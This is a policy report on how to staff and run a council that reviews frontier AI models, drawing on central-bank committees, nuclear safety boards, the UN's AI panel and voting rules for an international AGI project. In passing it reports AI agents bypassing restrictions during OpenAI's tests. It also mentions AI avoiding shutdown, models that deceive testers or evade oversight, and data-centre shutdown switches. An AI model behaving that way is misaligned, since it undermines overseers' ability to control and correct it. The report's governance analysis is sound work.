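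Members were more likely to be hawks if they had studied at a university linked to the Chicago school of economics, which is sceptical of government efforts to manage the economy. Doves had more often studied at universities where Keynesian economists, who favour such efforts, dominated. This suggests that "hawk" and "dove" describe beliefs about how the economy works as well as priorities.

Bordo and Istrefi also found that members born in periods of high inflation were more likely to become hawks, and those born in periods of high unemployment doves. Members born during the Great Depression dissented in favour of lower rates more often than members born before or after it. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, whose work Bordo and Istrefi discuss, looked at experience over a whole lifetime. They found that the inflation members had lived through helped to explain their dissents, forecasts and speeches,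 but, unlike Bordo and Istrefi, they found no such effect for unemployment.

Committee members' views are also related to how they were chosen. Bordo and Istrefi counted 37 hawks and eight doves among the regional presidents, whom local boards choose, and 14 hawks and 31 doves among the governors, whom the US president nominates. They also found that Republican presidents tended to appoint hawks and Democratic presidents doves. Eijffinger and colleagues, who inferred members' preferences from FOMC transcripts, likewise found the governors more dovish than the regional presidents, but they saw little evidence that the appointing president's politics mattered. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for the influence of party.

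A member's background influences their views but does not fix them. Almost a quarter of the members changed sides, many of them in three waves: during the high inflation of the 1970s, in the debate over inflation targets in the early 1990s, and in the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan argued that rising productivity was holding inflation down. Even so, a selection panel that recruits from a few universities or employers will probably get a narrower range of views than it expects, even if it never asks candidates for their opinions.

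### Insiders and outsiders at the Bank of England

Economists who have studied votes on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee disagree about whether its four outside members bring different views from the five insiders.

*Outsiders at the Bank of England's MPC* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2009) found that outsiders dissented more often than insiders and usually wanted lower rates. *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policymaking* (Besley, Meads and Surico, 2008) found no clear difference in how the two groups responded to the economic outlook. Hansen and McMahon found that outsiders came to favour lower rates only after they had served for some time. A study that pools all of a member's votes can miss a gap that develops over time.

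Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes offer another explanation for the conflict. They analysed the voting records and found that outsiders' views were much more spread out than those of insiders, who clustered together, but that outsiders were not reliably more dovish. If one outsider wants a much higher rate and another a much lower one, their average may match the insiders'. Studies that compare averages will then find little difference, even though the outsiders have widened the debate.

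Insiders at a central bank work with the same staff and forecasts every day, which could explain the clustering. Members drawn from a government AI institute's staff would be in a similar position, since they would already have discussed the test results with one another. Outsiders would be useful there even if they were no more cautious on average.

Appointing outsiders does not guarantee independence, however. Eijffinger and colleagues found a striking difference between internal and external members in Hungary, and connect it with highly politicised appointments. An outside member adds a separate judgement only if the government doesn't use the seat to install an ally.

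### What counts as expertise in AI risk

Central banks can recruit from an established profession. Of the FOMC members Bordo and Istrefi examined, just over half had a doctorate and about two thirds had studied economics or political economy. No comparable profession exists for catastrophic risks from AI, and people who are skilled at building models do not necessarily know how those models could cause a disaster.

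Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, addresses this problem in a hypothetical scenario where the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do so. A civilian board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one internally. Before each major step, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

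The paper looks for precedents in nuclear history. In 1945 the Interim Committee advised the US president on nuclear energy and on using the atomic bomb against Japan. It consulted four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Many scientists on the bomb project disagreed with the four physicists' conclusion. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants technical experts to be full members with binding votes. Votes would give the experts power, but four eminent people could still be unrepresentative of their field.

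According to the paper, a better model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires members to be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make binding rules, but the law doesn't require the commissioners to have any particular qualification.

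A requirement for "respected experts" works in nuclear safety because engineers broadly agree on who they are. In AI, the same requirement would leave much of that judgment to whoever makes the appointments. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that machine-learning researchers in general expect slower progress and less danger than people who work on safety, and that researchers at the leading laboratories expect AGI much sooner than academics do. An official could change a board's outlook by choosing which of these groups to appoint from, and could still call every member an expert.

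Hastings-Woodhouse also cites *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Those least familiar with such concepts were the least worried. But 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts who did not know the terms did not necessarily dismiss the danger.

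The link between familiarity and worry makes it harder to decide whether council members should have to be familiar with the risks. If learning about the risks makes experts more worried, a well-informed council should be more worried than the field, and its caution is justified. But if worried people are more likely to read about the risks, requiring familiarity would tilt the council towards one side without making it more accurate. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it measured knowledge and concern at the same time. An experiment could do so by giving unfamiliar experts the main arguments on both sides and measuring how their estimates change.

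A selection panel can test candidates' knowledge without rewarding a particular conclusion. It could ask them to explain the best case that a given model is dangerous and the best case that it isn't, and have people from each side mark the answers. Candidates would then pass or fail on how well they understand the arguments, whether they are sceptical or worried about the danger.

Expertise in AI risk is the ability to judge whether the evidence about a model supports a claim about the severe harm it could cause. This takes knowledge of how developers train and test models, of the kind of harm in question, and of how to reason about events too rare to estimate from past frequency. Very few people know all of this, so it makes more sense to require it of the council as a whole than of every member. Hastings-Woodhouse's own criterion, an understanding of loss of control and extreme misuse,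 is narrower. It suits some seats well, but a council chosen only on that basis might have no one who could spot a statistical error in a test report.

### Whether to seat known pessimists and optimists

A founder could go further and reserve some seats for people known to expect disaster and others for people known to doubt it. The main argument for this is that like-minded members miss the same things. Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, suspects that this happened at the Federal Reserve when inflation surged in 2021 (*Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views*, 2024). Lacker points out that economists outside the Fed disagreed widely at the time, while members of its rate-setting committee expressed few differences in speeches or votes. The Fed raised rates late. A more divided committee might have acted earlier, but a single episode cannot show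 that it would have.

Seating people who are known to disagree with each other could also make a council's agreements more persuasive. If a prominent pessimist and a prominent optimist both conclude that a model is safe to release, the public has more reason to believe them than if two optimists do.

One argument against reserving seats by opinion is that whoever decides what counts as balance can manipulate it. "Optimist" can mean someone who expects slow progress, thinks AI will be easy to control, or accepts the danger for the sake of the benefits. An official who wants a lenient council could appoint forceful optimists alongside mild pessimists and call it balanced. Members chosen for an opinion may also feel bound to keep it. Almost a quarter of FOMC members changed sides during their service, some in response to real changes in the economy. That would be harder for a member appointed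 as the committee's official hawk.

Packing a council can greatly change its decisions. Suppose a council of nine needs five votes to hold back a borderline model. Cautious members vote to hold it back 80 per cent of the time and relaxed members 20 per cent, and all vote independently. With five cautious members and four relaxed ones, the council holds the model back 61 per cent of the time. Replacing one cautious member with a relaxed one lowers this to 39 per cent, and replacing three instead of one lowers it to 11 per cent.

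The council's composition matters much less when the danger is obvious. If even relaxed members would each vote for a hold 85 per cent of the time, nine of them would impose one more than 99 times in 100. Packing the council therefore does the most damage on close decisions, which are also the ones outsiders will find hardest to prove wrong.

A ban on asking about opinions would not prevent packing either, because officials can select for views indirectly. The Fed may be an example. The Board of Governors used to review a regional bank's choice of president near the end of the search, but in recent years it has discussed lists of prospects early and suggested names. Lacker suspects that this steers the banks towards candidates who share the Board's views and are unlikely to disagree in public. In 2009 just over half of the regional presidents had published several papers in monetary economics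 or macroeconomics. By late 2021 all but two of those presidents had left, and no bank had appointed another with that background since 2011. Lacker is inferring the Board's motive, though the change in backgrounds is documented, and he acknowledges that several presidents without such a background were independent-minded.

Pessimists and optimists disagree partly about facts and partly about values. One member may think a model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack while another thinks 0.1 per cent. Two members who both say 1 per cent may still disagree about whether that is acceptable. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council warned that mixing estimates of risk with decisions about what to tolerate can distort the estimates. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on this report and proposes that a separate team do the estimating. A small council could get some of the same benefit by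 having members write down their probabilities before they discuss what to do.

On balance, opinion is a poor basis for reserving seats, but selectors should still consider it. They could shortlist candidates for each seat on competence alone, then ask them all the same dozen forecasting questions and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed danger. If two candidates were equally qualified, the selectors would prefer the one whose answers differed more from those of existing members. The council would publish the answers of those appointed so that outsiders could see whether its views were narrowing. Candidates could shade their answers to win a seat, but those appointed would then have forecasts they did not believe on the public record.

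The Nuclear Safety Board similarly limits how many members can come from one party, which prevents one side from dominating without assigning anyone a position to defend. This limit would be hard to copy directly because a person's outlook on AI is harder to identify than their party.

### A profile for a council of nine

The following profile is for a council that reviews test results and safety cases for frontier models and advises on their release. Each seat requires experience that someone outside the council can check.

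| Seat | Experience required | Reason for the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of dangerous capabilities | Has designed and run tests of frontier models for a government institute or an independent group | Most of the evidence will be test results, and someone must know what a test could have missed |
| Model training | Has trained large models and has since left the industry | Can judge what further training or better tools might get out of a model |
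| Loss of control | Has published research on how models deceive testers or evade oversight | Skill in machine learning does not guarantee this knowledge |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Has worked on biodefence or weapons control | Can tell whether a model's help removes a real obstacle for an attacker |
| Computer security | Has both attacked and defended large networks | Can assess the model's hacking ability and the company's protection against theft |
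| Safety engineering | Has reviewed safety cases for reactors, aircraft or similar systems | Has practice in rejecting a persuasive but incomplete argument |
| Statistics and forecasting | Has analysed rare events and has a scored record of forecasts | Can check the other members' probabilities and catch weak inferences from a few tests |
| Benefits and costs of delay | Has assessed medicines or other products for which late approval does harm | Can estimate what a false alarm would cost |
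| Public decision-making | Has served as a judge or regulator and written reasoned decisions on conflicting expert evidence | Can test whether the council's reasons make sense to people outside the field |

The seat for benefits and costs of delay balances five others that deal directly with ways a model could do harm, and whose holders will tend to notice danger first. Without someone who can estimate what would be lost by waiting, the council would have to guess at one of the two errors it is supposed to weigh. This seat is likely to be the most controversial because it may look reserved for an optimist, but the person in it could still believe that the risks are severe.

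Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. These are good sources for the seats on testing and loss of control. If they also supplied most of the other members, the council would have too narrow a mix of backgrounds, as the Federal Reserve has had. The seat for model training is harder to fill, since nearly everyone with the right experience has worked for a company whose models the council would judge.

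With one specialist per subject, eight members would have to rely on the ninth whenever a case depended on a question in biology, for example. The council could reduce that reliance by asking a second specialist, from outside the council, to review the same evidence and write an opinion before seeing the member's conclusion. If the two disagreed, the other members would know that the question was open and could ask for more tests before voting.

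## Seats for regions and countries

A council chosen purely for expertise could end up with nine members from one country. Founders who want to prevent this usually have one of three reasons, and each calls for a different kind of seat.

One reason to give regions seats is that people who live and work in a region know things about it that people at the centre don't. A member from Kenya might know that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. Regional members have no such advantage on questions like whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because a model that can do so in one region can do so in any other. For a member who is there only to supply information, a chance to speak matters more than a vote.

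Another reason is legitimacy, since people may accept a decision more readily if someone from their part of the world helped to make it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, took this view at the launch of an AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

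The third reason is bargaining. Countries have conflicting interests on questions such as who pays for oversight, who gets access to the best models and whose companies have to wait. If a body settles these questions, each government will want a delegate who follows its instructions.

No member can serve all three purposes well. A delegate under instructions adds no independent judgement about whether a model is dangerous, and an independent expert can't commit a government to anything. Members may also use their seats for purposes the founders didn't intend. For example, Congress gave the Federal Reserve a regional structure to bring in a broad perspective, but the regional presidents could use their votes to favour their own districts.

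### Whether regional members vote for their region

*Regional Dissent* (Bobrov, Kamdar and Ulate, 2024) tested this with votes from the 224 scheduled FOMC meetings between 1990 and 2017. It excluded the New York president, who never dissented in those years, which left four regional presidents' votes at each meeting, or 896 in total. These presidents dissented 89 times, 72 for tighter policy (higher interest rates) and 17 for looser policy.

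The researchers scored each dissent for looser policy as +1, each dissent for tighter policy as −1 and each vote with the majority as 0. They then estimated the equation

score = meeting effect + president effect + α × district inflation + β × district unemployment + error.

The meeting effect removes everything that was the same for all voters at a meeting, including national unemployment. The president effect removes any lasting tendency of a president to favour higher or lower rates. β then shows whether presidents lean towards lower rates when unemployment in their own district is relatively high.

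The estimate of β was 0.092. Bobrov and colleagues interpret this as a 9.2 percentage point rise in the chance of dissenting for looser policy when district unemployment is one point above the national rate. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 2 to 17 points. District inflation made no detectable difference.

The figure is easy to misread because the scoring treats dissents for looser and tighter policy as opposites. Presidents dissented for tighter policy in 8 per cent of the votes and for looser policy in only 2 per cent, so much of the effect probably comes from presidents in weak districts being less willing to demand higher rates and those in strong districts being more willing.

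Including unscheduled meetings or using a different measure of inflation barely changes the estimate. Adding New York lowers it to 5.9 points, as expected from 224 more votes with no dissents.

The evidence is weaker for the years when Alan Greenspan chaired the committee. The estimate is 5.6 points up to the end of 2005, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 13.3 points from 2006. Bobrov and colleagues suggest that Greenspan may have discouraged dissent, though they allow for another cause. Judging by the margins of error, the gap between the two periods could also be due to chance.

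Earlier studies mostly found little regional influence on votes. According to Bobrov and colleagues, Tootell (1991) found that regional conditions had little or no effect on presidents' votes between 1965 and 1985, and argued that presidents cared more about their reputation as national policymakers. Jung and Latsos (2015) found a regional bias in only a few presidents during the Greenspan years. These results need not contradict the newer one. When Bobrov and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the data available at earlier dates, there were too few dissents to detect the effect reliably until about 2015.

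The closest study to theirs, by Fos and Xu (2023), gives only partial support. Fos and Xu used growth in personal income instead of unemployment. They found a link between local inflation and dissent in general, but no clear effect of any local variable when they looked separately at dissents for tighter and for looser policy. District conditions probably influence some votes, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

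Dissenters lose the vote, so even a strong bias in dissents would not show that the committee sets the wrong interest rate. The FOMC's seven governors also outnumber its five voting regional presidents. At the European Central Bank, the national governors outnumber the six Executive Board members, so a similar bias there could decide the outcome.

### Better local knowledge or partiality

Bobrov and colleagues take no position on why presidents respond to local unemployment. Presidents may care more about their own district, perhaps because they answer to a local board of directors. They may also know their district better than the rest of the country and treat it as a sign of where the national economy is heading. For example, a president in Dallas hears a lot about oil, and one in San Francisco hears a lot about technology.

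Presidents' votes may improve the decision if the presidents have useful local knowledge, but pull it away from the national goal if they are partial to their regions. The local unemployment rate is public, so every other member can see it. Local knowledge can therefore explain the votes only if high local unemployment goes along with something less visible, such as what employers are telling the president about their hiring plans.

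One finding weakly suggests partiality. According to Bobrov and colleagues, Hayo and Neuenkirch (2013) found that presidents give regional information more weight in speeches at home than in speeches elsewhere. Presidents know the same facts wherever they speak, so the audience must make a difference. But they may talk about local conditions to a local audience just to be polite.

A better test would be whether high unemployment in a president's district predicts later national unemployment beyond what the committee's own forecast contains. If it does, presidents are right to take it into account, and if it doesn't, they are either mistaken or favouring their district.

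In an AI body, the equivalent of regional bias would be members going easier on companies from their own countries. The body could look for this in the same way, by comparing how members vote on a model from one member's country. But nine members deciding on ten models a year would cast only 90 votes, so they would need about ten years to match the 896 votes in the Federal Reserve study.

A simpler precaution is to let members speak but not vote on models from their own country. But most of the leading companies are American, so American members would lose their vote in a large share of the important cases. A body might instead apply the rule only to members with ties to the model's developer, and make sure that no country has enough members to block a decision.

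### How fixed seats drift from population

Regional seats can become unrepresentative even if every member is impartial. The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts date from 1914, and the present division of votes from 1942. New York has 20 per cent of the regional presidents' votes, Chicago and Cleveland have 10 per cent each, and each of the other nine districts has 6.7 per cent.

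The San Francisco district covers much of the American West. When the system began, only New York, Minneapolis and Dallas had more voting power per person than San Francisco. The West then grew much faster than the rest of the country while the votes stayed fixed. San Francisco now has the least voting power per person of any district. Its share of the votes is about a third of its share of the population and about a quarter of its share of economic output.

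The Minneapolis district has more than twice the voting share that its population would justify. Each of its residents has about six times as much weight on the committee as a resident of the San Francisco district.

Giving some districts more votes affects policy only if presidents' votes reflect local conditions, and not just a shared judgement of the national economy. Bobrov and colleagues infer from their results that policy may be biased towards the over-represented districts, but they don't measure the size of any such effect.

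The allocation of seats on an AI body could become outdated much sooner. If the founders gave seats to the countries with the most computing power or the leading companies, the allocation could be out of date within a few years, because those rankings can change that quickly. Countries that had fallen in the rankings would then have a strong reason to resist losing their seats, just as over-represented regions do.

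Founders can avoid some of this by writing a formula into the rules instead of a list of countries. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses a formula to set each national central bank's share of its capital. The formula gives equal weight to the country's population and economic output, and the ECB recalculates the shares every five years. A limit on members from any one country, like the EU scientific panel's maximum of three, is simpler. It prevents one country from dominating without entitling any country to a permanent seat.

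### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The resolution gives the panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The secretary-general proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them.

The panel has 40 seats and the United Nations has 193 member countries, so at least 153 countries have no citizen on the panel unless a member holds two nationalities. Each government does, however, have one vote on whether to appoint the proposed members.

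The secretary-general chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Without the limit on affiliation, a large AI developer could place several employees on the panel as long as they had different nationalities.

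The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote when the list came before the Assembly in February 2026. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

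The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the organisation should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Appointing more American experts would not have answered this objection, because it concerned whether the UN should have such a panel at all. But Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including close US allies such as Canada, Australia and South Korea.

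Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee. Ukraine's representative said that the nominee managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Members who serve "in a personal capacity" don't formally speak for their governments, but they can still depend on a government for a job, and a nationality limit doesn't prevent that.

The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a country that objected to one candidate had to accept that person or withhold support from the whole panel. A single vote protects individual experts from removal by governments that dislike their views. Founders could keep the single vote but let governments submit evidence of conflicts of interest beforehand, and have someone independent decide whether to replace a candidate.

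Several countries said what they expected from a legitimate panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, asked for fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. China wanted the panel to make capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) a core part of its work. Britain's representative put more weight on independence and scientific rigour, and urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Even a panel with diverse members may produce a report that omits minority views if it has no agreed way to record them.

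The panel has to issue an annual report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can also publish shorter briefs. The first brief, in September 2026, covered the AI agents that bypassed restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests. The panel could examine this incident at an American company, even though the American government had voted against appointing the panel's members, because an assessment doesn't require any government's consent. But a decision to stop a company would need the support of a government with authority over it.

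### Equal votes and weighted votes

Countries that make binding decisions together have to settle how much each vote counts. *lit review of some international organisations*, an online survey, traces how voting rules have changed. International organisations at first required unanimity. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and after the First World War some commodity organisations began to give larger members more votes. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank adopted weighted votes at the end of the Second World War. Most of the UN uses majority votes, although the five permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries opposed weighted voting.

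If countries have equal votes, small ones can outvote the large ones that will bear most of the burden, and the large ones may leave if there is no way to force them to comply. Weighted votes make large countries more likely to stay but may give small ones no influence. Under simple majority rule, for example, a country with 52 per cent of the votes can decide every question alone.

In the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, votes on interest rates count equally. On shareholder matters, such as the bank's capital and the division of its profits and losses, Article 10.3 of the bank's statute weights each governor's vote by the capital that their national central bank holds and gives Executive Board members no vote. When these decisions need a qualified majority, supporters must represent at least two thirds of the capital and at least half of the shareholders.

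Germany's central bank holds more than a fifth of the European Central Bank's capital, and Malta's holds about a thousandth. The German governor's vote on dividing profits therefore counts about 200 times as much as the Maltese governor's, but their votes count equally when both vote on interest rates.

It makes sense not to weight the governors' votes on interest rates, because they share a mandate for the whole euro area and may not take instructions from their governments, so each contributes a judgement about the same question. When they divide profits, one central bank's gain is another's loss, and it is reasonable for those who put in more money to have more say. An international AI body could make the same distinction, giving its members equal votes on whether a model is dangerous and weighted votes on membership fees or shares of computing power.

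Weighted votes can also persuade a dominant country to join a project that it could carry out alone. In the early 1960s, the United States could have built a satellite communications system by itself, but it joined other countries in creating Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, the American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the votes. To decide important matters, it still needed the support of other members holding at least another 12.5 per cent of the votes.

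Intelsat's founders accepted a large American majority to get the project started. Its permanent agreement, which came into force in 1973, reduced American control. Each member's investment share now depended on how much it used the network, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board of governors. Each country also had one vote in a separate assembly.

### A plan based on Intelsat

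*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this model to AI. Several governments would jointly fund and control a project to build AGI, and its members would agree not to train frontier models outside it without permission. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* makes a more limited case and does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

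The plan reserves founding membership for nine countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Forethought argues that a small group can agree faster and that these countries have real bargaining power, but admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". China could join later, but not as a founder.

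The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the rules. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would not get votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority of the weighted votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

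Suppose that, before anyone else joins, the nine founders vote on whether to release a model's weights. The eight smaller founders share the 15 per cent equally, and the shares set aside for others carry no votes yet. The founders then have 67 votes, of which the United States has 52. The table gives the results for two possible splits.

| Rule | US and three others in favour | All eight others in favour, US against |
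|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote, simple majority | Fails with 4 of 9 | Passes with 8 of 9 |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | Passes with 86% | Fails with 22% |
| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority | Passes with 86% | Fails with 22% |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and six of nine founders | Fails, with too few founders | Fails, with too few weighted votes |

Five countries can stop a release that the United States wants if votes are equal, but not if votes are only weighted, even with a two-thirds requirement. The combined rule stops the release in both cases, because it needs the United States and at least five others to agree. That is a sensible default for publishing model weights, since nobody can take them back.

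The requirement for six founders is essential here, but it appears only in the plan's main text. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two thirds of the "vote share" and doesn't mention a separate count of founders. Under this rule, the United States in the example could make every major decision alone, because it would have 78 per cent of the votes. Its influence would be the same if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes.

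The drafters could avoid American control by requiring two thirds of all shares, including those without votes. But the nine founders together hold 67 per cent, barely above two thirds, so any one of them, including New Zealand, could block a major decision until other countries joined.

Another weakness is that enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision. With more than a third of the votes, the United States could block any enforcement action against itself. The treaty could prevent this by barring a country from voting on its own alleged violation. It could also let a smaller majority suspend that country's access during an investigation.

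Formal votes would have little effect if the country hosting the computers could ignore them. Forethought therefore proposes placing half of the computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. However, if each founder could use the switches alone, each would have a veto over the operation of the data centres, regardless of the voting rules.

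Forethought argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project by influencing only a few decisions. This makes American participation more plausible, but it also makes the line between major and routine decisions very important. A series of routine training decisions could produce a dangerous model before the founders vote on deploying it, so the start of each very large training run should probably count as a major decision too.

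### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken a different approach with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by 9 November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

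The agreement covers the organisation's structure, membership and decision-making procedure. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) says that members will follow the principles of sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, but it does not describe the voting rule. Sovereign equality suggests one vote for each country, but it is also compatible with consensus. Consensus would allow any member, including China, to block a decision, while majority rule would allow the smaller members to outvote China.

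The voting rule is less urgent because the organisation plans to support the UN's role in AI governance, connect countries that have technology with those that need it, and help developing countries build AI skills. According to Xinhua, membership will not place unnecessary restrictions on any country's AI development. Large countries have little to lose from equal votes in a body that mostly offers training and cooperation. If the organisation later tried to limit who could train or release frontier models, China would have as much reason as the United States to want a larger vote or a veto.

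## Rotating the right to vote

A body that represents many regions or countries can end up with more members than its founders want voting at once. The Federal Reserve and the ECB deal with this by rotating votes among members, who all keep their seats and may speak at every meeting.

### How the Federal Reserve rotates votes

The governors and the New York Fed president have permanent votes on the FOMC. A 1942 law divides the other eleven districts into four groups with one vote each, and the presidents in each group take turns holding that vote for a year. The Federal Reserve publishes the order several years ahead.

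| Group | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Each president votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, Philadelphia, Richmond | Philadelphia | Richmond | Boston | One year in three |
| Cleveland, Chicago | Cleveland | Chicago | Cleveland | One year in two |
| Atlanta, St. Louis, Dallas | Dallas | Atlanta | St. Louis | One year in three |
| Minneapolis, Kansas City, San Francisco | Minneapolis | San Francisco | Kansas City | One year in three |

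Cleveland and Chicago vote more often because of their economic importance in the early twentieth century. The San Francisco Fed (2025) mentions the influence of the Ohio River valley and of Chicago's manufacturing and transport industries.

If a voter can't attend, an alternate votes instead. In 2026 the alternates for the four rotating seats come from Richmond, Chicago, Atlanta and San Francisco, the districts that will vote in 2027. An absence doesn't have to leave a vote unused, whereas on the EU's scientific panel it can.

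One-year turns create long gaps between votes. If the Fed holds only six rate-setting meetings in 2028, as its chairman expects, the Boston president will vote six times that year and then not again until 2031.

### How the European Central Bank rotates votes

Voting rights in the ECB's Governing Council rotate every month. The six Executive Board members always vote, and the national governors share another 15 votes. According to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014, updated January 2026), the governors from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands share four of these votes, and the other 16 governors share 11.

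A governor from one of the five large countries therefore votes 80 per cent of the time (4/5), and each of the others votes 69 per cent of the time (11/16). In any month, one governor from the large countries and five of the others have no vote.

*A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) puts the number of governors without a vote at four, which was correct for the larger group before Bulgaria joined. In the bank's monthly calendar for 2026 drawn up without Bulgaria, also titled *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council*, 15 governors share 132 monthly votes over the year. That is eleven votes a month, so four governors in the group go without a vote each month. With a sixteenth governor and the same eleven votes, five governors go without.

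The ECB ranks countries by a formula that gives five sixths of the weight to economic output and one sixth to the size of the financial sector. In a 2015 paper for CIDOB, a research centre in Barcelona, Anda Patarau criticises the use of financial sector size. Luxembourg's financial institutions held assets worth more than 15 times the country's annual output, so Luxembourg would eventually vote as often as Poland, a far larger country. Patarau would use population instead, because stable prices benefit everyone and not just banks.

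If a 22nd country adopts the euro, the governors will split into three groups. The five largest countries will still share four votes, the next eleven will share eight, and the remaining six will share three.

| Euro area countries | Five largest | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 73% | None |
| 21 (now) | 80% | 69% | None |
| 22 | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 27 | 80% | 57% | 38% |

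Another member would thus give most of the middle-ranked countries slightly more votes than they have now, and the lowest-ranked six fewer. An AI body that expects to grow could likewise write such steps into its rules in advance, so that members don't have to renegotiate their votes whenever someone joins.

### What rotation changes

Rotation mainly gives the permanent voters more weight. The Fed's governors have seven of the FOMC's 12 votes, but they would have only seven of 19 if every president voted. The ECB's Executive Board has 29 per cent of the votes and would have 22 per cent without rotation. The Fed's governors can still lose their majority if enough of their seats are empty, as at the FOMC's meeting in August 2018, when five presidents and three governors voted. Rotation doesn't shorten meetings much, because members without a vote still speak.

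Baez Seara and Deyanova say that the right to argue may matter as much as the right to vote, because the Governing Council mostly decides by consensus. The ECB says that rotation has not changed how the council reaches decisions. The FOMC's votes also tend to be unanimous, and researchers can use its long record to test whether the right to vote still makes a difference.

### Whether voting districts influence interest rates

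In *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?*, Fos and Xu (2022) relied on the same fact as Hack and colleagues, that a president's turn to vote is unrelated to the economy. If inflation in Dallas affects interest rates only in years when the Dallas president votes, the vote is the likely reason.

They collected 472 FOMC decisions on interest rates from 1969 to 2019 and estimated the equation

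change in rate = α + β₁ × inflation in voting districts + β₂ × inflation in non-voting districts + τ × previous rate + error.

If the committee gave every district equal attention, voting districts would matter only in proportion to their number, whereas β₂ would be zero if the committee considered only districts with a vote.

Across all the decisions, the estimates were too imprecise to tell these possibilities apart. Fos and Xu therefore looked at the half of meetings where inflation differed most between districts, since it hardly matters who votes when inflation is the same everywhere. They also left out December 2008 to December 2015, when the Fed's rate was close to zero and it relied mostly on other tools.

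That left 206 meetings. When average inflation in the voting districts was one standard deviation higher, the committee raised its rate by about 13 basis points more, roughly half a normal step. With the near-zero years included, the figure was 10 basis points. Inflation in non-voting districts had no detectable effect in either case.

In the 206 meetings, β₁ was about 0.42 and β₂ about 0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.15. Judging by these standard errors, the gap between the two could be due to chance. Fos and Xu provide better evidence by comparing the real voting schedule with 5,000 imaginary ones, in which New York always votes and the other four districts are drawn at random each year. Only about 3 per cent of the imaginary schedules gave the voting districts an effect as statistically strong as the real one did.

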